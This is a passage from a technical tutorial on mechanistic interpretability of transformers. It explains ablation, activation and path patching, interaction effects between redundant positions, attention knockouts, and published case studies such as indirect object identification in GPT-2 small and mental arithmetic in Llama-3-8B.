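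They then retested the published circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The original study ablated whole components by replacing their outputs with averages, distinguished between token positions, and reported a score of 87 percent. Ablating the links between components instead raised scores substantially. Using states from other prompts in place of averages lowered them, as did ablating at every token position rather than only those the circuit specified. Some combinations of these choices scored above 100 percent and others below 0. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablated individual links at specific positions, had a median score well above 100 percent.

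The score also depended on the order of averaging. The original study averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then calculated one percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores. For example, if the full model has logit differences of 10 and 0.1 on two prompts and the circuit has 9 and 0.5, the first method gives 94 percent. The second gives 295 percent, the mean of 90 and 500. On real prompts, a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, so the spread of scores deserves as much attention as the mean.

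Some of the disagreement between methods arises because they measure different things. Miller and colleagues also tested a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its links carries only information about token positions. Replacing that link's value with one from another input changes nothing, because the position information is identical, but replacing it with zeros breaks the computation. Whether the link belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task. Similarly, a sweep with matched landmarks can show that the landmark's identity has only one route, while a sweep with zeros might show that the model also needs several other positions to recognise that the sentence asks for a city.

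### Patching part of a state

A researcher who has found a bottleneck may want to know which part of its vector carries the signal. Instead of replacing the full vector, they can patch along one direction $v$ of length 1:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big(v \cdot h' - v \cdot h\big)\, v$$

where $h$ is the current vector and $h'$ is the vector from the other run. This changes the component along $v$ and leaves the rest alone.

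Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can work even when the model doesn't normally use that direction. For example, suppose a network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals $x$. The first value doesn't affect the output, and the second is always 0. Running the network on 1 gives $(1, 0, 1)$, and patching in the run on 5 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes this to $(3, 2, 1)$. Of the first two values, only the first differs between the runs, but the patch spreads that difference over both. The output is now 5, as if the input had been 5, although the third value, which the network normally relies on, is still 1.

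Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small that contributes very little to indirect object identification. They call this an interpretability illusion and expect it to be common in MLPs between two communicating components, and less common in the residual stream.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that the phenomenon is likely to be common but reject the label "illusion". Makelov and colleagues had tested for an illusion by removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and checking whether the patch became much weaker. When Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third hidden value in the toy network, which both sides accept as genuine, the patch lost 80 percent of its effect. They also question the evidence from GPT-2, where patching the MLP directions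 produced the intended answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure.

The reply shows that the proposed test can reject genuine directions, but a successful patch along a direction still doesn't establish that the model normally uses that direction to carry the signal. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tries to reduce the risk of this mistake by choosing parts of the residual stream that vary as independently as possible, rather than those with the largest patching effect.

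Replacing the full state at a position avoids this problem, because the model itself produced the inserted vector. A researcher who patches a direction can compare the result with that of patching a larger part of the state that contains the direction. In the toy network, replacing the first two hidden values completely gives $(5, 0, 1)$, and the output stays at 1.

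## Removing several positions together

When either of two positions is enough to produce the behaviour, ablating one position at a time misses both, but ablating them together reveals the redundancy. With more than a few positions, there are too many combinations to test, so researchers have to choose the ones that rule out as many redundant routes as possible.

### Damage as a function of the set

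Let $S$ be the set of positions that a researcher ablates at some layer. The damage $D(S)$ is the resulting fall in the logit difference:

$$D(S) = \mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{S}$$

Ablating nothing does no damage, so $D(\varnothing) = 0$. Each position is either ablated or left alone, so $n$ positions give $2^n$ possible sets, which is 4 for two positions and 512 for nine.

The interaction between two positions is the damage from ablating both minus the damage from ablating each alone:

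$$I(A,B) = D(\{A,B\}) - D(\{A\}) - D(\{B\})$$

With a clean logit difference of 5 and a corrupted one of −1, as in the earlier examples, complete loss is 6.

| How A and B combine | Damage from ablating A | Damage from ablating B | Damage from ablating both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (OR) | 0 | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| The model needs both (AND) | 6 | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| Each supplies half (additive) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

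A positive interaction suggests redundancy, because ablating B does more damage once A is gone. If the interaction is negative, the damage from the two ablations partly overlaps.

A one-layer transformer can produce these patterns. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built one in which two attention heads each output 1. ReLU is a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If $x$ is the sum of the two outputs, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ equals 1 only when both heads are intact, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ equals 1 when at least one head is intact, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ equals $x$.

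Chen and colleagues also looked for the three patterns in GPT-2 small, on indirect object identification. They first sorted links by whether ablating, restoring or both had identified them as important, then removed one or two links into the same component. Removing a second AND link did little further damage. Removing one OR link had little effect, and removing two additive links did much more damage than removing one. The inputs to an OR combination almost always came from heads with the same function, while AND combinations usually joined heads with different functions. However, the sorting is sensitive to the sizes of the circuits found by ablating and restoring. If the ablation circuit has many more links than the restoring circuit, the sorting mislabels some additive links as AND.

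Large positive interactions occur in real models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, ablating the three name movers together with eight backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

The choice of measure can create an interaction. In the additive row, the logit difference falls from 5 to 2 after either ablation and to −1 after both. If only the two answers are possible, the probability of the correct one falls from 99.3 percent to 88.1 and then to 26.9. Each ablation alone lowers it by 11 percentage points and the two together lower it by 72, so the interaction is about +50. Accuracy is even more misleading, because the correct answer still ranks first after either ablation and drops to second only after both, which makes two independent contributions indistinguishable from a redundant pair.

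Pairs can also be too small a unit. Suppose any one of three positions is enough to carry the behaviour. Ablating one or two of them then does no damage, so every pairwise interaction is zero, and the behaviour disappears only when all three are gone. Gong and colleagues use a general formula for the interaction of a set $T$, which alternately adds and subtracts the effects of ablating its subsets. They apply it to whole vectors of logits, and it carries over to the logit difference:

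$$I(T) = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|}\, D(A), \qquad D(S) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq S} I(T)$$

For the three redundant positions, the three-way interaction is 6 and all smaller ones are 0.

Computing every interaction takes one run per subset of positions. Gong and colleagues show that comparing two effects can replace much of this work. The first is the damage from ablating a position $u$ in the intact model. The second is the extra damage from ablating $u$ after a set $S$ has been ablated, which is $D(S \cup \{u\}) - D(S)$. The difference between the two equals the sum of all interactions, of every order, that link $u$ to members of $S$. In the OR row, ablating B causes 0 damage while A is intact and 6 once A has been ablated.

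### Cumulative ablation

Cumulative ablation applies this idea along a sequence of positions:

1. Choose a layer, a source of replacement states and an order for the positions.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the first position ablated, then with the first two, then the first three, until all of them are ablated.
4. Record the extra damage at each step.
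5. Repeat the procedure in at least one other order, such as the reverse.

The extra damage from removing a position depends on which positions have already been removed. The table shows the logit difference when A and B are fully redundant and C is irrelevant.

| Order of removal | After one | After two | After three | Step with the whole drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | −1 | −1 | B |
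| B, A, C | 5 | −1 | −1 | A |
| A, C, B | 5 | 5 | −1 | B |
| B, C, A | 5 | 5 | −1 | A |

If positions A and B are redundant, the whole drop appears at whichever one the researcher removes last, so someone who tried only the order A, C, B might conclude that B was the sole carrier and A did nothing. If the model needs both positions, the drop appears at whichever one is removed first. Each position's drop is the same in every order only if the contributions are additive.

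A curve that stays flat and then collapses at the last position therefore doesn't prove that this position is a bottleneck. Kulumba and colleagues found such a curve for a nine-token trigger, but they also ablated the last position alone.

Automated searches for circuits have the same weakness. A common greedy search removes links one at a time in a fixed order and restores a link only if removing it changes the output by at least a set threshold. When two links are redundant, the search discards the first one it tests and keeps the second. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that none of the three search methods it studies identifies both inputs to an OR gate. Methods that use gradients to estimate each link's effect with all the other links intact can miss both inputs, because removing either one alone doesn't change the output.

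A greedy search can also give different results from run to run. Chen and colleagues repeated such a search 30 times on indirect object identification, with circuits of 1,000 links. On average, pairs of circuits differed by about 22 more links when the search used only ablation than when it combined ablation with restoring.

Damage doesn't have to rise with each removal. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) applied cumulative ablation to OLMoE, a model that splits the MLP in each layer into many experts and activates only a few for each token. The experiment removed the active experts in order of the weight the model gave them and measured the increase in loss, a score for how badly the model predicts the text. In layer 7, the mean increase was 0.016 after two removals, 0.010 after three and 0.022 after four. The dip after the third removal is small and was measured on 500 tokens, so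 it could be noise. A larger dip would suggest that removing the third expert had reversed some of the earlier damage.

The same experiment shows how an average can mislead. In layer 15, the mean increase reached 0.354 after five removals. After seven, the median was still below 0.02, but the 95th percentile was 2.633. The remaining experts were enough for most tokens, but a minority had large increases. A cumulative curve for positions could hide a similar split between prompts, so researchers should also plot results for individual prompts.

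Researchers who only need to know where the behaviour breaks can save runs with a binary search. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) discusses a method of this kind, in which the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of components. For nine positions in a fixed order, the search needs at most four runs to find a step at which the behaviour disappears, though the answer depends on the order.

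### What the others could do

A researcher who suspects that position $p$ is a bottleneck might ablate every other position and find that the model still gives the right answer. This shows that the model doesn't need the other positions, but they might still be able to carry the behaviour without $p$. If another position $q$ is fully redundant with $p$, the result is the same, because $p$ is enough. The researcher also needs to ablate $p$ and leave $q$ clean. If the model still gives the right answer, there is a redundant route.

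Ablating every position except $p$ at one layer is the same experiment as restoring $p$ in the corrupted run, provided that both use the same saved states. Either way, the next layer receives the clean state at $p$ and corrupted states everywhere else, so the outputs should match, and a researcher can use this to check the code. If ablating all the other positions doesn't change the output, that is evidence that $p$ is sufficient, even though the experiment removes things and looks like a test of necessity.

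Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes, each sufficient to produce it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research systematically misses such causes because it relies on a counterfactual account of causation associated with David Lewis. On the simplest version, event B depends on event A if B would not have happened without A. If an effect has two sufficient causes, it would still have happened if only one had been absent, so it appears to depend on neither.

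The same limit applies when researchers choose a set of positions by role. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) studies a model that follows routes through a grid. Given a loop such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", the model should name the starting point, "aa". At each layer in turn, the researchers zero the states of every direction word except the last and leave the place names intact. If the model still completes the loop, it no longer needs the earlier direction words from that layer onwards. Those words' states might still contain the route, in a form that later layers could use if the other positions failed.

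### Two tests for every subset

Under one assumption, two ablations are enough to predict the result of every possible combination. The assumption, called monotonicity, is that removing more positions never repairs the behaviour:

$$D(S) \le D(T) \quad \text{whenever } S \subseteq T$$

Let $p$ be the candidate and $O$ the set of all other positions under study. In the first test, ablating $p$ alone causes complete loss. In the second, ablating all of $O$ causes no loss.

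Now take any set $S$. If it contains $p$, then it includes everything that the first test removed, so $D(S) \ge D(\{p\})$ and the behaviour is gone. If it doesn't contain $p$, then it removes nothing that the second test left in place, so

$$0 = D(\varnothing) \le D(S) \le D(O) = 0$$

and the behaviour is unaffected. The behaviour therefore disappears exactly when the set includes $p$. Of the 512 subsets of nine positions, 256 include the candidate and 256 don't, and two ablated runs settle them all.

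Real measurements are rarely exactly 0 or 100 percent, but the argument also works with bounds. Suppose ablating $p$ alone gives 96 percent mitigation and ablating all the other positions together gives 3 percent. If monotonicity holds, ablating any set that includes $p$ gives at least 96 percent, and ablating any set that excludes it gives at most 3 percent, regardless of the number of positions.

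The conclusion applies only to the positions tested. If a prompt has 40 tokens and the researcher tests nine, the signal could still travel through one of the remaining 31. The two tests must also use the same layer, prompts and replacement states.

Hadad and colleagues rely on the same kind of assumption when they prove that an algorithm finds a minimal circuit, meaning one from which nothing more can be removed. They study vision models, where software can sometimes verify a property for a whole continuous range of inputs. Language-model researchers usually have to test monotonicity on a sample of prompts and subsets.

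### When removing more repairs the behaviour

Monotonicity can fail, and when it does, the two tests give a false result with no indication of the error. The table gives the logit difference for every subset of three positions in three hypothetical models.

| Ablated positions | $p$ is the only route | $q$ blocks a route through $r$ | $q$ and $r$ must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
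| $p$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $q$ | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| $r$ | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| $q$ and $r$ | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| $p$ and $q$ | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| $p$ and $r$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 |

All three models pass both tests. Ablating $p$ alone lowers the logit difference to −1, and ablating $q$ and $r$ together leaves it at 5.

In the second model, however, $r$ has a copy of the signal that later layers don't use while $q$ is intact. Ablating $p$ and $q$ together restores the behaviour through $r$. This could happen because attention weights sum to one. A head that normally puts nearly all its weight on $q$ might shift it to $r$ when the replacement state at $q$ has a key that matches the query less well. Ablating $p$ alone doesn't reveal this compensation because it starts only when $q$ is also removed.

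In the third model, the behaviour depends on $q$ and $r$ as well as $p$. Suppose $q$ and $r$ each hold part of a name, and a later component checks that the parts belong together. Corrupting one part creates a mismatch. Corrupting both with states from the same prompt makes the parts match again, so the second corruption cancels the effect of the first.

Hadad and colleagues give a small logical example of cancellation. Their network combines true-or-false values with XOR, which returns true when an odd number of its inputs are true. One circuit contains the correct answer and two copies of an irrelevant value, which cancel each other out. Removing any one of the three components breaks the circuit, but removing both copies leaves the correct answer. A search that tries only single removals would stop too early and classify all three components as necessary.

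For a candidate among nine positions, we can catch the simplest failures with 26 runs:

- Ablate each position alone, which takes nine runs. These include the first of the two tests and can reveal another position that the behaviour depends on, as in the third model.
- Ablate every position except one, which takes another nine. These include the second test and show whether any other position can carry the behaviour by itself, as $r$ can in the second model.
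- Ablate the candidate together with each other position in turn. These eight runs can reveal a route that opens when one more position is gone, even if that route needs several of the remaining positions.

The first eighteen runs are an ordinary ablation sweep and restoration sweep at one layer, and the eight pairs are the only addition.

Finding more complicated failures requires ablating larger groups of positions. Sensible groups include the tokens of one word, or all the positions that a particular attention head reads, because these are likely to interact. Random subsets can also be tested. If 59 randomly chosen subsets all behave as the rule predicts, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of subsets break it. But 5 percent of 512 subsets is about 25, so this check could easily miss a route that opens only when one unusual combination is ablated.

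### A task that survives the loss of a layer's attention

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, found a clear case of redundancy in small two-layer transformers. Each prompt contains four strings of five symbols, each followed by one of its own symbols, either always the first or always the last. The network has to infer the rule and apply it to a fifth string. Under the copy-last rule, the answer for "gxlkt" is "t".

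Bruijns and colleagues studied whether the order in which a network learns two tasks affects how selectively later fine-tuning can suppress one of them. In one version of the training, 90 percent of the early prompts used the copy-last rule, and this share gradually fell to 50 percent. They then replaced the output of the second layer's attention with its average over many prompts. Accuracy fell to 2 percent on copy-first but remained at 99.1 percent on copy-last.

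This suggests that the second layer's attention plays no role in copy-last. Bruijns and colleagues then made corrupted prompts by changing the symbols after the four example strings to fit the other rule, which lowered accuracy on the original task to about 3 percent. When they restored parts of the second layer from the clean run, the results pointed to a different conclusion.

| Restored in layer 2 | Recovery of copy-last accuracy |
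|---|---|
| Queries | 0% |
| Keys | 39% |
| Values | 19% |
| Keys and values | 100% |
| Input to the MLP | 89% |

The second layer's attention is therefore sufficient for copy-last but not necessary, so removing it would not switch copy-last off. Bruijns and colleagues explain that the first layer's attention has already written the answer into the residual stream, where the second layer's MLP can read it. This is the OR pattern, with sublayers in place of positions.

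The keys and values interact. Restoring only the keys recovers 39 percent and restoring only the values recovers 19 percent, which adds up to 58, but restoring both recovers everything. In a restoring experiment, this surplus means that the parts work together, whereas in an ablation experiment it would be a sign of redundancy. An interaction between keys and values fits how attention works, since the keys help determine where a head reads and the values determine what it copies.

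The 89 percent for the MLP is weaker evidence for a separate route than it seems, because the MLP's input already includes the output of the second layer's attention, so restoring it also restores some of that route. Better evidence is that copy-last persists when the attention output is replaced by an average. The separate recovery figures also varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 34 points for the keys, so the balance between the two routes probably varies too.

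Networks trained from the start on an equal mix of the two tasks had no such redundancy. Restoring the keys alone recovered 99 percent of copy-last accuracy, and restoring the MLP's input recovered almost nothing. Averaging the attention output lowered copy-last accuracy to 42.9 percent. Only 22 of 100 networks trained this way learned both tasks well enough for Bruijns and colleagues to include them.

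The copy-first results from the networks with the uneven schedule raise a problem for matched replacement. Corrupting a copy-first prompt turns it into a copy-last prompt. When Bruijns and colleagues replaced the second layer's keys and values on copy-last prompts with those from the matching copy-first prompts, the networks answered with the first symbol 99.6 percent of the time. Matched replacement of the keys and values therefore makes the networks fail at copy-last, although averaging the attention output barely affects their performance. The replacement probably causes this failure because the matched states also supply the copy-first rule, which overrides the correct answer from the first layer.

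With matched prompts, the keys and values pass both the restoring test and the ablating test completely, as a sole route would, even though a second route exists. Passing both tests shows that they determine which of the two rules the network follows, but not what happens when they carry neither rule. A suspected bottleneck for the Colosseum's identity could also pass both tests despite a second route, because a replacement state from the Eiffel Tower prompt might override a weaker route that still carries the right landmark. Repeating the ablation with a neutral state, such as an average over many landmarks or the optimal constant of Li and Janson, would test for this.

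## Cutting attention links between positions

Replacing the state at a position removes the information held there. It also changes what the position attends to in later layers, because each attention head computes a position's query from the state at that position. If the behaviour disappears, either effect could be responsible.

Suppose that attention heads have copied the landmark's identity from position 5 to position 10 of the Colosseum prompt by layer 40. A researcher replaces the state at position 10 with noise at that layer, and the model no longer answers "Rome". This could mean that position 10 held the only copy that later layers could use. Alternatively, heads in layers 41 to 80 might have been able to copy the identity again from position 5, whose state is still clean. That would require a query at position 10 that matches the key at position 5, and noise is unlikely to produce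 one. The ablation can therefore hide a redundant route by removing both the copy and the query needed to replace it, which we can call the lost-query problem.

Matched prompts reduce the problem when they leave the query intact. The Eiffel Tower prompt also calls for a city, so its state at position 10 should produce a similar query, which could retrieve the Colosseum's identity from position 5. Matched prompts don't help if the query depends on the information that differs between them. For example, a head might attend to the rest of a trigger phrase only after the state at the query position encodes the first word.

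Cutting attention links is an alternative that leaves the state in place and blocks only its access to chosen positions.

### Attention knockout

Geva and colleagues used this approach when they blocked the last position from attending to the subject of a factual prompt. Their method, attention knockout, has five steps:

1. Choose a reading position $r$, a set $C$ of positions that it must not read, and one or more layers.
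2. Run the model as usual until it has computed the attention scores in the first of those layers.
3. In every head, set the score between $r$ and each position in $C$ to minus infinity.
4. Apply the softmax, which turns those scores into weights of exactly zero.
5. Continue the run, repeating steps 3 and 4 in each chosen layer, and compare the output with that of the intact model.

The causal mask works in the same way, so a knockout amounts to a stricter mask. The remaining weights must still add up to one. If $A_{rj}$ is the weight that softmax would otherwise give to position $j$, the new weight is

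$$A'_{rj} = \frac{A_{rj}}{1-\sum_{c \in C} A_{rc}} \quad \text{for } j \notin C, \qquad A'_{rc} = 0 \quad \text{for } c \in C$$

If a head gives position 5 a weight of 0.8, cutting that link makes every other weight five times as large. The head then writes much more of the other positions' values than usual, which could disrupt the behaviour even if position 5 carried nothing relevant.

Cutting similar links that should not matter gives a baseline for this side effect. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) studies heads that connect an identity with a cultural item mentioned earlier in the prompt. Its control cuts the link to the item from an unassociated identity. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) tests what the marker of each answer option reads, and its control blocks other kinds of links in the same layers.

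Some variants change more than the attention scores. For example, Kulumba and colleagues set the stored keys and values of their trigger tokens to zero. A token with a zero key can still receive some attention weight.

### Keeping the first token visible

In many models, tokens attend strongly to the first token of the input, often a special token that marks the beginning. This is called an attention sink. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.90, its own position 0.05, and all others combined 0.05. If we block everything except the head's own position, that position's weight rises from 0.05 to 1. If we also leave the first token visible, that weight rises only to about 0.053.

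In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) found that blocking attention to the first token severely reduced performance on arithmetic, so they left that token visible throughout. Leaving it visible doesn't open a route for the information under study, because the first token's state can't depend on later tokens.

### Routes around a cut

A knockout closes only the chosen links, so information can still travel through the positions in between.

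*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. With the question placed after the image, blocking the answer position from attending to the question at every layer lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532. The tokens between the question and the answer could still attend to the question, and the answer position could attend to those tokens. The 0.056 loss therefore measures what the direct link adds to the indirect routes, not how much the answer depends on the question. A broader knockout that also cut off the tokens in between gave less clean results.

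The links a knockout cuts determine what it tests. Blocking one position's access to the source tests whether that position reads the source directly, while blocking access for every later position tests whether the source information has to leave its own position in the chosen layers.

### Cumulative knockouts over layers

A cumulative knockout extends the cut one layer at a time. The forward version starts at the bottom of the network and blocks the attention links in the first layer, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. The reverse version starts at the top and works down.

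A forward cut leaves only the later reads, and a reverse cut leaves only the earlier ones. If the behaviour survives either cut, the remaining reads are enough to produce it. Using both cuts can reveal redundancy across layers, much as removing positions in different orders can reveal redundancy across positions. The table covers the case where the readout position can get the information directly from the source in layer 5, layer 9 or both, and by no other route.

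| How the reads combine | Forward version breaks the behaviour at | Reverse version breaks it at |
|---|---|---|
| Only layer 5 supplies the information | layer 5 | layer 5 |
| Either layer is enough | layer 9 | layer 5 |
| The model needs both | layer 5 | layer 9 |

If the forward version breaks the behaviour at a later layer than the reverse version does, the two sets of reads can replace each other.

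The forward version also addresses the lost-query problem. It stops source information from reaching the readout position early but leaves the rest of that position's state in place, including any information from other positions that helps form the query. If the behaviour disappears even though all later links are open, a missing query is a less likely explanation than it is after overwriting the whole state. A missing query is still possible if the later query depends partly on an early read of the source.

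### Path patching in two stages

Unlike a knockout, which removes a link completely, path patching changes what one component passes to another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which describes the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, gives a path patching procedure in which the sender is an attention head and there are one or more receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream.

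The first stage works out what the receiver would get if only the sender changed:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a new prompt, and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender its output from the new prompt and hold every other head at its original output. Recompute the MLPs and the normalisation.
3. Save the input that the receiver would have in this run.

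The second stage measures what difference this makes:

4. Run the original prompt once more. Insert the saved input at the receiver and let the model compute everything else normally.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the original run.

Replacing the sender's output in a single run would mix several effects, because the change could reach the receiver through other heads or reach the answer without passing through the receiver. The first stage excludes the other heads, and the second excludes routes that bypass the receiver.

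Only attention moves information between positions, so holding the other heads fixed keeps the change at the positions where the sender wrote it, and the receiver must read it there. Each test therefore covers one step of a route. A researcher can reconstruct a longer route by treating the receiver as the next sender or by working backwards from the output.

Path patching can also separate changes in where a head attends from changes in what it copies, which an ordinary ablation combines. Patching the head's value input changes what it copies, but the head still attends to the same positions because its query and keys are unchanged. Patching its query input changes where it attends.

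Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extend the method to any set of paths by giving each path its own copy of the input. For a network with two layer functions, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and a residual stream, the expanded version is

$$G(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big)$$

When all four copies are equal, this is the ordinary network. To test whether the second layer uses the output of the first, we change only $x_3$. If the network's output stays the same, that path doesn't matter for these inputs.

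### Arithmetic with very few links

Mamidanna and colleagues looked for the least communication between tokens that still lets a model do mental arithmetic, which means giving the answer in one token without writing out any steps. Their main task was A + B + C, with numbers from 0 to 100, in Llama-3-8B. This model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and represents each of these numbers as one token. A natural strategy would be to compute A + B at the position of B, which would then be a collecting position, and add C later.

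They first made the tokens "wait", so that no position could learn which numbers stood at the others. Their method, context-aware mean ablation, replaces the state at position $t$ after the first $W$ layers with an average:

$$\tilde{x}_t^{(W)} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P(x \mid x_t)}\big[m(x', t, W)\big]$$

Here $m(x',t,W)$ is the state that the model computes at position $t$ after $W$ layers on prompt $x'$. The average runs over prompts of the same task that have the same token at position $t$. For "42 + 20 + 15 =", the new state at "20" is an average over sums whose second number is 20 and whose first number varies. It retains the information that 20 is the second number in a sum, but contains no information about 42. The state at the last position contains no information about any of the three numbers.

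In the remaining layers, attention-based peeking limits each position $q$ to a set $K_q$ of positions it can attend to, and sets its attention scores for all other positions to minus infinity. A position with full peeking can attend to every earlier position, while one with self-peeking can attend only to itself and the first token.

The search had three stages:

1. They lengthened the waiting period and left all later layers intact. Performance stayed high for up to 15 waiting layers, numbered 0 to 14, and collapsed at 16.
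2. With 15 waiting layers, they restricted every position except the last to self-peeking. Performance did not fall.
3. They shortened the period in which the last position could read the others. Two layers, 15 and 16, were enough.

In the remaining 15 layers, the last position could attend only to itself and the first token. Mamidanna and colleagues measure faithfulness as the share of the full model's correct answers that the reduced model (the subgraph) also gets right. The subgraph scored 0.995 on A + B + C. It cannot add A and B at an earlier position, because no position receives information about another number until layer 15, and then only the last one does. Within this subgraph, the readout position is a bottleneck for the sum from the end of layer 16 onwards.

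Very few of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 do the reading. Mamidanna and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever head had the smallest effect, and after 59 removals the subgraph still had 95.5 percent accuracy. Removing one more head lowered this to 93.0 percent, a second to 64.5 and a third to 8.5. Among the last five heads, head 21 of layer 16 attends mainly to the first of the three numbers, head 13 of layer 15 to the second and head 3 of layer 15 to the third.

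### Where the subgraph fails

The same links worked for several, but not all, other ways of asking for a sum or difference. The full model correctly answered about 90 percent or more of the prompts of each type in this table.

| Type of prompt | Faithfulness, A + B | Faithfulness, A − B |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | 0.854 | 0.987 |
| "The sum of A and B is" or the equivalent for a difference | 1.000 | 1.000 |
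| Question and answer | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Instruction ("If you add…") | 0.995 | 0.905 |
| Word problem about cookies | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Python program | 0.001 | 0.020 |

The route that Mamidanna and colleagues found for written sums is not a general route for arithmetic in this model. They suggest that word problems and programs require components outside the subgraph, because the model has to determine what each number refers to and what to do with it.

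Two older models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J-6B, gave weaker results. They had no sharp boundary between settings that worked and settings that failed. After only nine waiting layers, they needed a longer reading period, seven layers for Pythia-6.9B and eight for GPT-J-6B. Faithfulness ranged from 0.44 to 0.79 on sums, differences, products and quotients of two numbers. Both models were poor at these tasks to begin with, answering no more than 59 percent of any type correctly.

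The method of waiting also mattered. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four alternatives to their average in Llama-3-8B:

- copying each token's original embedding past the waiting layers
- averaging over prompts made of random tokens
- letting each token attend only to itself and the first token
- running each token through the waiting layers in a separate prompt

All four scored zero. They either gave later layers states unlike any they normally receive or left the tokens without the context of an arithmetic problem. The successful average shows that, in the first 15 layers, tokens need only general context from one another, such as the fact that they are part of a sum. A researcher who had tried only the third alternative might have concluded that tokens need to exchange numbers in those layers.

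### Does the intact model use other links?

*All for One* calls the subgraph both sufficient and necessary in its abstract. The score of 0.995 is evidence only of sufficiency, because the intact model might also add A and B at the position of B and send the result to the last position, a redundant route that the subgraph leaves out.

Some of the paper's other experiments bear on necessity. The first stage of the search replaces the early states but leaves every later link open. Performance collapses at 16 waiting layers, which suggests that reads from layer 16 onwards cannot make up for the missing reads in layer 15. However, the replacement also overwrites the last position's state, so the lost-query problem applies. Performance was still high with 15 waiting layers, so the queries in layer 15 must have survived the averaging, but the queries in layer 16 may depend on what the last position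 read in layer 15.

Single-layer knockouts in the full model provide more direct evidence. Mamidanna and colleagues blocked the last position from reading any earlier token except the first, in one layer at a time, leaving everything else intact. Blocking these reads at layer 15 caused a large drop in performance on all the tasks, and blocking them at layer 16 affected all but two. Other routes in the model therefore can't fully replace these reads.

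The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that the subgraph is the whole mechanism. Cutting layer 13 in the full model also lowered performance on A − B − C and A − B + C. Yet layer 13 falls within the waiting period, and the subgraph scores 0.995 on A − B − C without any number-specific reading there. The full model may use a link in layer 13 that it would not need if the surrounding computation were different, or the cut may disrupt later layers in a way that the average does not. Mamidanna and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct.

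They also repeated the head removal in the full model. Accuracy on A + B + C was still 98.8 percent after they removed 59 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16, and the remaining five were the same as in the subgraph. Removing those five lowered accuracy to 0.8 percent. This is good evidence that the model needs some of these heads, although the loss attributed to each one depends on the order of removal.

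*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) supports a boundary at about the same depth. It zeroes the output of every attention sublayer from a chosen layer to the top of the network. Accuracy on three-digit addition hardly changed when the cut started at layer 17 or later, but collapsed when it started at layer 16 or earlier. The study's layer ranges end at 32, so its numbering may be one higher than that of Mamidanna and colleagues. The result shows that the model doesn't need attention above the boundary, but it doesn't rule out multiple routes below it.

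We could test for the partial sum directly with a patching experiment that replaces the state at B, just before layer 15, with the state from a prompt that has the same B but a different A. If the answer moved towards the other prompt's sum, the intact model would be using information about A stored at B. The average used for waiting removes that information without supplying a competing value, so it could leave the answer unchanged even if the model normally used both routes.

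### What one digit's route carries

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested a similar idea in small transformers with ten layers. The input gives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and the model must report that digit of $N$ in base $B$:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For example, 255 in base 16 has the digits 15 and 15, so the answer is 15 for both $D=0$ and $D=1$. The model writes each answer as two decimal digits. Three networks trained from different random starts averaged 99.83 percent accuracy on held-out combinations of numbers and bases.

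The token for $D$ comes after $N$ and $B$, so its position could compute the quotient $N/B^D$ and send it to the output. Linear probes made this plausible by predicting the quotient from that position in layer 2 with an $R^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A linear model given only $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached 0.50. However, probes could already decode much of this information in untrained networks.

Darade and Thorat then blocked attention to the token for $D$ from the two output positions that predict the answer. No other tokens lie between that token and the output, so no intermediate position can relay the information around the cut. They number the layers from 0.

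| Direction | Layers blocked | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow to deep | 0 | 99.83% |
| Shallow to deep | 0–1 | 73.08% |
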